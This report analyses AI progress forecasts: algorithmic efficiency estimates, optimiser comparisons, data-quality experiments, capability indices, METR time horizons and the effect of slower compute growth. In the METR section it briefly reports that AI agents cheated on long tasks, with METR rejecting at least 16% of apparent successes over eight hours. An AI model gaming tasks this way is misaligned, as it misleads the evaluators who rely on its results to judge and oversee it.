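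A reasonable central assumption for advancing the frontier is about 3× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 10×. The lower end allows for part of Whitfill's criticism, and the upper end allows for rapid gains in post-training. Scher's median of 16× is a better starting point for catching up with an existing model, though recent benchmarks and distillation probably inflate it.

Over five years, an efficiency gain of 1.5× a year multiplies effective compute by about 8, a gain of 3× by 243 and a gain of 10× by 100,000. Epoch AI's interval for the growth of training compute implies an increase of between 1,000 and 7,800 times over the same period. Uncertainty about efficiency therefore affects a five-year forecast far more than uncertainty about the past growth rate of training compute.

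## Where the savings come from and whether they depend on more compute

A forecaster who expects training compute to grow more slowly needs to know what produced past efficiency gains. If researchers keep finding better methods, gains can continue while training runs stay the same size. If most of the gains come from a few older methods that work better in larger runs, efficiency gains will slow as compute growth slows. Better training data is another possible source, and developers can improve it without larger runs.

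### Removing one innovation at a time

Researchers at MIT led by Hans Gundlach tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain up to 2023 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

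| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Rescales the numbers entering a block of the network instead of those leaving it | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Adjusts the size of the change to each weight | 1.67–1.87× |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | Replaces the simple function between matrix multiplications | 1.17× |
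| Cosine schedule | Sets how the learning rate falls during training | Less than 1.05× |

Multiplying the gains from each improvement between the LSTM and the modern transformer predicts a total gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. When the researchers put four older components back into the transformer at once, it needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although separate tests had predicted about 3.5 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the Model T. Components that developers chose to work together lose more efficiency when only one of them changes.

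Some innovations are hard to test in small models, so the researchers took estimates from other work: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A lead that grows with compute

The 7.9× gain applies to transformers trained with about 10^15 FLOP, less than a billionth of GPT-4's training compute. To see how the gain changes with scale, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design. Reducible error was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers.

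Because of this small difference, an LSTM can keep up with a transformer only if its compute grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power of 1.39 (0.093 ÷ 0.067). Each time the transformer gets 10 times as much compute, the LSTM needs 24 times as much, so the transformer's lead grows 2.4-fold. The older and newer transformers had nearly the same exponent, 0.089 and 0.093, so the smaller innovations give roughly the same gain at any scale.

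The researchers extended these curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a frontier training run in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data by another 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The first two gains grow with compute, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which the researchers use because gains multiply. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years.

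The 3,360× estimate is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. It leaves out gains from better datasets and tokenisation, and including outside estimates of those would raise it to about 16,000×.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, a 25% smaller difference between the two exponents would give a total of 485×, and a 25% larger difference would give 35,860×.

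The LSTM curve may also be too pessimistic. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale up transformers, but few have done the same for LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. In earlier comparisons, transformers improved faster than LSTMs in speech recognition but not clearly in translation. The size of the transformer's lead at 10^22 FLOP is therefore very uncertain. However, scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every variation the MIT researchers tried.

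### The balance between model size and data

A developer can spend a given amount of compute on a large model and little text, or on a smaller model and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, which was smaller than its rivals but trained on far more text. Its researchers fitted this formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

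loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

The table applies both recommendations to a training run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP.

| Recommendation | Parameters | Tokens | Error from model size | Error from data | Total reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The older recommendation leaves most of the error in the data term. A developer using the newer balance could reach the same 0.53 with 3.7 times less compute. By the same formulas, the saving grows with scale, from 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP to about 18× at 10^24. This helps explain why the mistake lasted two years. It wasted little compute until training runs became large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

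The saving at 10^24 FLOP is hypothetical, because no leading developer still follows the 2020 advice. Developers who have already changed the balance can't gain from the correction again. The formula is a fit, so its results for very large runs are extrapolations.

### How the reference changes the rate of progress

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured yearly rate of progress depends on the baseline. In an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers using the same method but more compute each year. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against those there is no progress.

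(The second result assumes that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models doesn't grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that found it does, with estimates of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20.)

Steven Byrnes makes a related criticism in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, arguing that the eight-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models* largely reflects a one-time switch to transformers, whose value grew as developers scaled them up. One reader objected that the study's data include models of different sizes from the same years, which should in principle make it possible to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. In practice, the two are hard to separate because the newer models usually also used more compute.

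A forecaster can easily count such gains twice. A tenfold increase in compute cuts a transformer's reducible error by 19% (10^−0.093 ≈ 0.81). The same increase raises effective compute 24-fold when measured against LSTMs, and 24 times the compute also cuts reducible error by 19% on the LSTM's flatter curve. But a forecaster who applies the 24-fold increase to the transformer's curve will predict a 26% cut. Effective compute and the scaling law therefore have to use the same reference method.

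### The case for better data

Ho doubts that changes to the learning algorithm alone can explain the pace of progress, and he reviews the case that much of that progress came from data. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected and often synthetic text that targets the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on training data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but is far more capable, though Alibaba also trained it on many more tokens.

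The data and scale explanations partly concern different measurements. The 22,000-fold estimate is based on how well models predict fixed collections of text. Data that teaches a model to solve mathematics problems barely improves its predictions of Wikipedia articles, but it can greatly improve its score on a mathematics test. Better data should therefore explain more of the gains on benchmarks than of the gains in text prediction.

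A test published in September 2026, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites, directly compared the effects of data and model design. The experimenters chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12. Replacing GPT-2's recipe, from 2019, with OLMo 2's reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

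Multiplying the two gives 44×, but changing both together saved only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. This shortfall resembles the one in the MIT experiments. The grid experiment therefore supports a much lower yearly rate than most estimates based on published models.

The experimenters warn that their result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large one can learn from almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large compute budget would have to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites evidence that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until not filtering works best.

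The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Most were multiple-choice questions in English, which favour datasets of educational web pages. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 dataset. Which recipe represented each year and how well the experimenters tuned it also affected the results. The experimenters did not test synthetic data.

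A low figure for model recipes also understates what they do, because many changes keep large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't appear in a small run. These changes let developers use more compute, but they don't reduce the compute needed at a given scale.

### What AdamW and Muon do at each step

Optimisers are a good test of how well claimed savings hold up, because researchers have compared them under controlled conditions. The optimiser AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. At each step it divides the first by the square root of the second and moves the weight in proportion to the result. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 therefore moves as far as one with a steady gradient of 10, while a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign barely moves. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

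Muon keeps only the average of the gradients. Suppose the gradients are steady and their averages for one layer form a matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). AdamW changes all four weights by the same amount, so its update has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). This changes the layer's output for the input (1, 1) but not for the input (1, −1), where the changes cancel out.

The gradient also includes the change needed for (1, −1), but this signal is nine times weaker than the one for (1, 1). Muon makes the two signals about equally strong. Its ideal update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which changes the output equally for both inputs.

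To get there, Muon scales the matrix down and then repeats a short series of matrix multiplications five times. Each round turns a signal of strength s into:

3.4445 × s − 4.7750 × s³ + 2.0315 × s⁵

In the example, the two strengths start at 0.99 and 0.11 and end at 0.70 and 0.75. The final values are nearly equal, which is what matters, even though neither is exactly 1. Developers use Muon only for the matrices inside the network and keep AdamW for the remaining weights, such as the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers.

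### What careful comparisons found

Researchers have often claimed that their new optimisers train models with half the compute AdamW needs. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these claims relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made AdamW train a model with 100 million parameters up to twice as fast.

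They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately. For models with about 0.1 billion parameters, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens as the best alternatives. At 1.2 billion parameters, it needed only 1.1 times as many as Muon, and Muon scored no better on other tests. From fitted curves, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Later work suggests that part of this decline also came from tuning. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to each model's width and depth. Muon then kept an advantage of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without the right adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared. Small mistakes matter because loss falls slowly with compute. With a scaling exponent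 of 0.05, a 2% error in loss looks like a 40% difference in compute.

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, preserved the gain in another way, by keeping the overall size of each weight matrix constant so that each step changed only its direction. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version of Muon matched AdamW trained on 20–30% more tokens, compared with about 10% more for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion parameters, it reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

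Khona and colleagues found that the advantage of Muon and SOAP over AdamW held for models with up to 72 billion parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek trained GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 with Muon. These choices are evidence that Muon works at scale, but companies may also value its stability with large batches.

A saving of 1.1× to 1.4× is plausible for a well-tuned large model, and a developer gets it once, when it switches. When training compute grows 5× a year, a 1.4× saving equals about two and a half months of that growth.

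### Fewer operations and less clock time

Most of these comparisons count tokens, but developers pay for chip time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) measured both on a single A100, using language models with 18 million and 34 million parameters. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of tokens, but a higher loss after the same amount of time. Muon's update took 56–63% of the training time, compared with about 9% for AdamW's.

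The computation needed for Muon's update depends on the size of the weight matrices, not on the number of tokens in the batch. Akhtar and colleagues used only 4,096 tokens per step, so the update made up a large share of the work in each step. In large runs with good software, Muon can add less than 10% to the time per step. Their result therefore mainly shows that small experiments can exaggerate Muon's overhead.

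Public speed contests provide data over a longer period. Since 2024, participants have competed to train a model the size of GPT-2's smallest version on eight H100s, aiming to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text in the shortest time. The organisers publish the code and training curve for each record, so readers can estimate how many operations each record run used.

Between 2024 and 2026, the number of operations fell almost as much as the training time. Running the same operations faster contributed only about 1.1×, because the contest started from code that already used FlashAttention and other optimisations. Between 2019 and 2024, running the operations more efficiently may have cut training time by a factor of two or more, but the records for GPT-2 are too poor to be sure.

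Another track of the contest fixes the model and data and counts only training steps. Wen and colleagues report that AdamW needed 5,625 steps, Muon 3,325 and the best entry 3,125. Muon's apparent 1.7× advantage is larger than in the careful comparisons. Tuning probably explains part of this advantage, since AdamW needed only 4,875 steps when the weight matrices had a constant size.

From 2019 to 2026, the compute needed to train a model of this size with fixed data fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year. This rate may be too high for larger models, because contest participants can use tricks that suit only this model and target. It may also be too low, because the rules exclude better data and the runs are too small to benefit from methods that work best at scale.

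Byrnes looks at a project that allowed better training data. By early 2026, its model, nanochat, matched the largest GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train. GPT-2 had cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning methods 5×, better use of the chips 2.5× and better data 8×. Byrnes chose these guesses to match the total, but they show how training costs can fall 600-fold with only a fivefold improvement in learning methods.

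Byrnes also suspects that companies sometimes report better utilisation as an efficiency gain, which leads to the double counting described earlier for FlashAttention. If utilisation falls from 60% to 40% after a developer buys more chips, and its engineers bring it back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5× improvement in algorithms.

### If training compute grows more slowly

Scale-dependent methods and better data probably both contributed. The switch to transformers best explains the long-run fall in the compute needed to predict text, but better data is a stronger explanation for recent gains on benchmarks. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains can't easily explain.

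Byrnes believes that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning methods have saved less than 10× since 2018, or about 1.3× a year. He says he isn't an expert and has never trained a language model. One critic listed more than a dozen newer methods that the MIT team did not test, including ways to divide a model into many small experts and to store less data for attention. One of the MIT researchers replied that their study covered only innovations up to 2023. Byrnes raised his estimate after such comments, but few of these methods have been independently measured at large scale.

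If scale dependence explains most past progress, a slowdown in compute growth will also slow measured efficiency gains. With the MIT exponents, a transformer's lead over an LSTM grows 1.9× a year when compute grows 5× a year, 1.3× a year when compute grows 2×, and not at all when compute stays constant. Using an earlier version of the MIT results, Forethought calculates that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 7 months at the historical growth in compute. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the amount needed would have halved only every 13 months, with most of that progress coming from the transformer.

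New methods would also be harder to find. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and test. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI and says that many ideas look good in small experiments but not in large ones. If compute merely stopped growing, researchers could still test ideas in runs as large as today's, but they would lose access to methods that help only in larger ones.

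Gains from data could continue for longer. Developers can pay experts for new examples, build better practice tasks for reinforcement learning and use existing models to write training text. But there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a finite supply of web pages, and no public experiment shows how much synthetic data can improve frontier models.

Post-training is harder to classify. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from 10 times the compute. Reinforcement learning works only if a model sometimes succeeds at a task, so it may have depended on earlier growth in compute. Once models are good enough, developers might improve the method for years without larger training runs.

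The experiments at a fixed small scale suggest that efficiency could keep improving by roughly 1.6× a year without growth in training compute, before counting post-training. That is well below the previous section's central assumption of 3× a year. If compute growth slows from 5× to 2× a year and efficiency still improves by 3×, effective compute grows 6× a year, or about 7,800-fold in five years. If efficiency improves by only 1.6×, effective compute grows 3.2× a year, or about 340-fold in five years. Forecasters who expect compute growth to slow should therefore also assume a lower rate for efficiency, unless they expect data and post-training to make up the difference.

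## How growth in compute turns into growth in capability

Effective compute describes the resources behind a model, but most forecasts are about what the model can do. A forecaster can express capability as prediction error, a combined benchmark score or the length of task a model can finish. Of these measures, prediction error is the most closely linked to compute, and task length to useful work. No established formula relates prediction error to task length, which makes the step from compute to capability the weakest in the forecast.

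### Prediction error

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI developers track loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which is the same quantity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the next token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens (e^0.91).

OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A scaling law gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to reach that range. With a scaling exponent (α) of 0.1, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes 23 times the effective compute if loss cannot fall below 0.5, and 315 times if it cannot fall below 0.6. If effective compute grows 15× a year (5× from training compute and 3× from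 efficiency), these increases would take 1.2 and 2.1 years, respectively.

Loss also covers only pretraining, the first large pass over text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this objection in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He set OpenAI's published losses against scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the figures:

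| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points less than o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

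Comparing losses is difficult even when the models come from one company. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens. For example, a file of 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.91 each has a total loss of 910. If a new tokeniser cuts the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.01 per token and looks worse. The change of tokeniser could hide some progress after GPT-4, but it can't explain the table, because all four models there use the newer one.

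Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared between companies. Kaplan adds that developers could game the measure if limits depended on it. Loss is therefore most useful to a developer that wants to predict how strong its next pretrained model will be.

### What a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means

Epoch AI introduced the index in October 2025. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and includes a model only if it has at least four scores. A statistical model gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, so that they match the known scores as closely as possible:

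expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 131 points scores 6%, one at 145 scores 50% and one at 159 scores 94%. A 14-point gain can therefore take a model from failing most of the benchmark to passing half of it. On a much easier or harder benchmark, the same gain would barely change the score.

Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). Only differences between scores are meaningful because the zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

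Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the best score on the index had risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points.

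Reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Epoch AI dates the index's speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. In its scores, the top result among models without reasoning rose 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then another 10 by February 2025, a rate of about 11 points a year. The average of 6 points a year combines these two periods. The trend's starting point, GPT-4's score, is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130.

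Comparing models within a family shows how many points extra compute adds to benchmark scores. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, and did the same with the Llama 2 models, so within each family training compute is proportional to the number of parameters.

| Comparison | Increase in compute | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10× | 15.2 | 15 |
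| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 8.8× | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 5.8× | 3.5 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion | 51× | 13.6 | 8 |

The last step in the Llama 3.1 family brought the smallest gain per tenfold increase in compute. Whitfill and colleagues, who found a similar flattening in time horizons, suggest this may be because Meta increased only the number of parameters, while developers usually increase the amount of text as well. If a tenfold increase brings 8 points, a rise of 14 points a year requires effective compute to grow 56× a year. If it brings 15 points, 8× is enough. With training compute growing 5× a year, better methods and data must have contributed between 1.7× and 11× a year. This is close to the range of 1.5× to 10× chosen earlier but doesn't independently support it, because Ho and colleagues also relied on Llama models.

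### The length of task a model can finish

METR measures capability in hours of human work. It hires professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

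An agent with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so the two hours don't measure how long it works. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

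Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* reports that horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR (2026) found in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over its full record and every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later METR figure of 129 days for the period since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, horizons grow about 7× a year.

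The newest figures are the least reliable, because the agents now complete most of METR's tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR had no figure for GPT-5.5 or several other recent models. Cheating also makes the figures less reliable. According to Metavert, METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and rejected at least 16% of them.

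METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and the people METR hires take longer than someone who already knows the project. A horizon of 12 hours is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace an experienced employee for a day and a half.

### The GPT-5 case

GPT-5 came out only five months after GPT-4.5 and probably took less training compute, but it scored 12.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Four Epoch AI researchers explained in September 2025 that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning.

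At the exchange rates from the Llama families, a gain of 12.4 points from compute alone would have required between 6.5× and 35× as much compute. Ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order, so total training compute is a poor guide to capability when developers change how they divide it.

The case doesn't show that compute stopped mattering. GPT-4.5 had little reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the two models differ in training method as well as in training compute. GPT-5 also uses more compute to answer hard questions, and training compute figures exclude this. OpenAI also needed compute for the experiments it ran to work out how to do the post-training. Epoch AI expected that GPT-6 probably wouldn't repeat the decline in training compute.

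Developers can also gain only so much by moving compute into reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning makes up 1 unit of a 100-unit training run. Increasing it tenfold raises the total to 109 units, a second tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099. The first two increases together less than double the total, but once reinforcement learning makes up most of the run, it can grow only about as fast as the run itself. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, predicts for this reason that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

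### Longer thinking and its cost

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models showed a tenfold efficiency gain on some tests, which they compare to the gain from the transformer. The tests that benefit most involve mathematics, science and similar problems with checkable answers, so forecasters shouldn't apply the tenfold gain to every ability.

Reasoning saves training compute but uses more compute for each answer. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10^25 FLOP, uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A direct answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 10^14 FLOP, and a reasoned answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2×10^15. To get the same gain without reasoning, the developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model about three times as large, whose direct answers would take 3.2×10^14 FLOP.

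The reasoning model saves 9×10^25 FLOP in training but uses about 1.7×10^15 more for each answer. The saving is gone after roughly 54 billion answers, which a service giving a billion answers a day would reach in under two months. A tenfold efficiency gain in training therefore doesn't reduce total compute tenfold. Developers can make the saving last longer by using long reasoning only for hard questions.

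Inference compute matters for time horizons too, because agents that work on long tasks produce many tokens. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, notes that o1 and o3 use more compute at inference than earlier models. Part of the growth in horizons therefore depends on the supply of inference chips.

### What a slowdown in compute would do to time horizons

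Whitfill and colleagues built a model that connects the growth of compute to the growth of horizons. It assumes that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute:

growth rate of efficiency ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

E is the compute used for experiments and A is the level of efficiency. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. For efficiency to keep growing at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute.

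One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95, which means each doubling of compute for training and experiments brings about 0.95 doublings of efficiency. If that compute grows 4× a year, it doubles twice and efficiency doubles 1.9 times, so effective compute doubles 3.9 times. The horizon grows with roughly the 0.45th power of effective compute, so it doubles about 1.8 times a year, or every 7 months. If compute grows only 2× a year, all these doubling rates halve and the horizon takes 14 months to double.

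Whitfill and colleagues use a simpler version of the same relationship in their forecast. They measured how fast OpenAI's horizons and research compute grew between 2018 and 2025, and assumed that the ratio of the two growth rates would stay the same. They based future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, which were disclosed in press reports. These projections imply that compute will keep growing at nearly the old pace until about 2028 and then grow more slowly.

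| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones, because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period. Suppose horizons double twice a year for two years and once a year after that. A milestone four doublings away arrives on time, one eight doublings away arrives two years late, and one twelve doublings away arrives four years late.

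The results depend on the assumption that each doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95% when they replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. But the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for diminishing returns increased the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

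Another assumption is that compute, not the number of researchers, limits the search for better methods. Accounting for human researchers makes little difference. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The model excludes the possibility that AI systems do enough of the research to keep progress going without more compute.

OpenAI's projections from 2025 are now old, but a forecaster can put newer figures into the same model. If growth in the leading developers' compute slows from 4× a year to 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, the doubling time rises from 7 months to 10.6 months (7 × log 4 / log 2.5).

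### The case for data and training methods

Recent time horizons have grown faster than this model predicts. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4× a year, which should have doubled horizons every 7 months, but METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is closer to 4 months. Individual AI models provide weaker evidence of faster growth. Starting from GPT-5's 3-hour horizon, a 7-month doubling time gives 5.4 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice that, but the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, fits the slower trend.

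Sam McCandlish said in December that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms, not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He put the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models at less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that Claude Opus 4.6 is one of these models. Opus 4.6 scored 8 points higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index and, if he is right, used less than a fifth of the training compute.

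This is strong evidence against forecasting capability from the size of the largest training run, but weaker evidence against Whitfill and colleagues, whose model includes all the compute a developer uses for research. Anthropic may have found its efficient methods through experiments that took far more compute than the final runs, and McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation. The disagreement is about whether developers could have found the same methods, and built the same training data, with much less compute for experiments. Past trends can't settle this, because compute, staff and spending on data all grew together.

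A forecaster can still use the exchange rates for a rough conversion. The table applies them to two growth rates for effective compute. The faster rate combines 5× growth in training compute with a 3× efficiency gain, and the slower rate combines 2× growth with a 1.6× gain.

| Effective compute | Index points per year | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 15× a year | 9–18 | 7 months |
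| Grows 3.2× a year | 4–8 | 16 months |
| Observed recently | 14 | About 4 months |

The index has risen about as fast as expected in the faster case, but time horizons have grown faster than expected in either case. Reinforcement learning may explain this, since developers train models heavily on automatically scored programming tasks, much like METR's. If so, the extra growth in horizons is weak evidence of faster progress in other kinds of work, and forecasters of general capability should give more weight to the index.

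## Testing the growth rates that forecasts assume

Most forecasts of AI progress depend on a few yearly growth rates, even when they are presented as a date or a story. A reader can check those rates without settling how compute turns into capability. The first step is to find the growth rates the forecast assumes for training compute and efficiency, and convert both to yearly factors. The reader can then compare them with measured rates and work out whether chips, electricity, money or the time it takes to move data would limit growth first. The last step is to recalculate the forecast with slower growth to see how much of its conclusion still holds.

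The main rates for comparison are Epoch AI's 5× a year for training compute and 2.5× for chips sold, and the central estimate of 3× for efficiency.

### Epoch AI's path to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. A run of that size would continue the growth rate at the time, about 4× a year. The forecast covers only raw compute, not efficiency gains.

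Grok 4 used about 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025, so the forecast requires a 400-fold increase. If the large run comes at the start of 2030, compute must grow by 400^(1/4.5), or 3.8× a year, for 4.5 years. The required rate falls to 3.3× a year for a run in the middle of 2030 and 3.0× for one at the end of the year. All three rates are below the measured 5× a year and below the 4× lower bound of its confidence interval.

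A later starting point makes the forecast look harder to meet. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026. If nothing larger appears by the end of the year, compute must grow 5.5× a year from then to reach 2×10^29 FLOP in mid-2030, or 4.5× a year to reach it by the end of 2030. The growth rate needed may lie between those calculated from the earlier and later starting points, because a larger run could have gone unreported.

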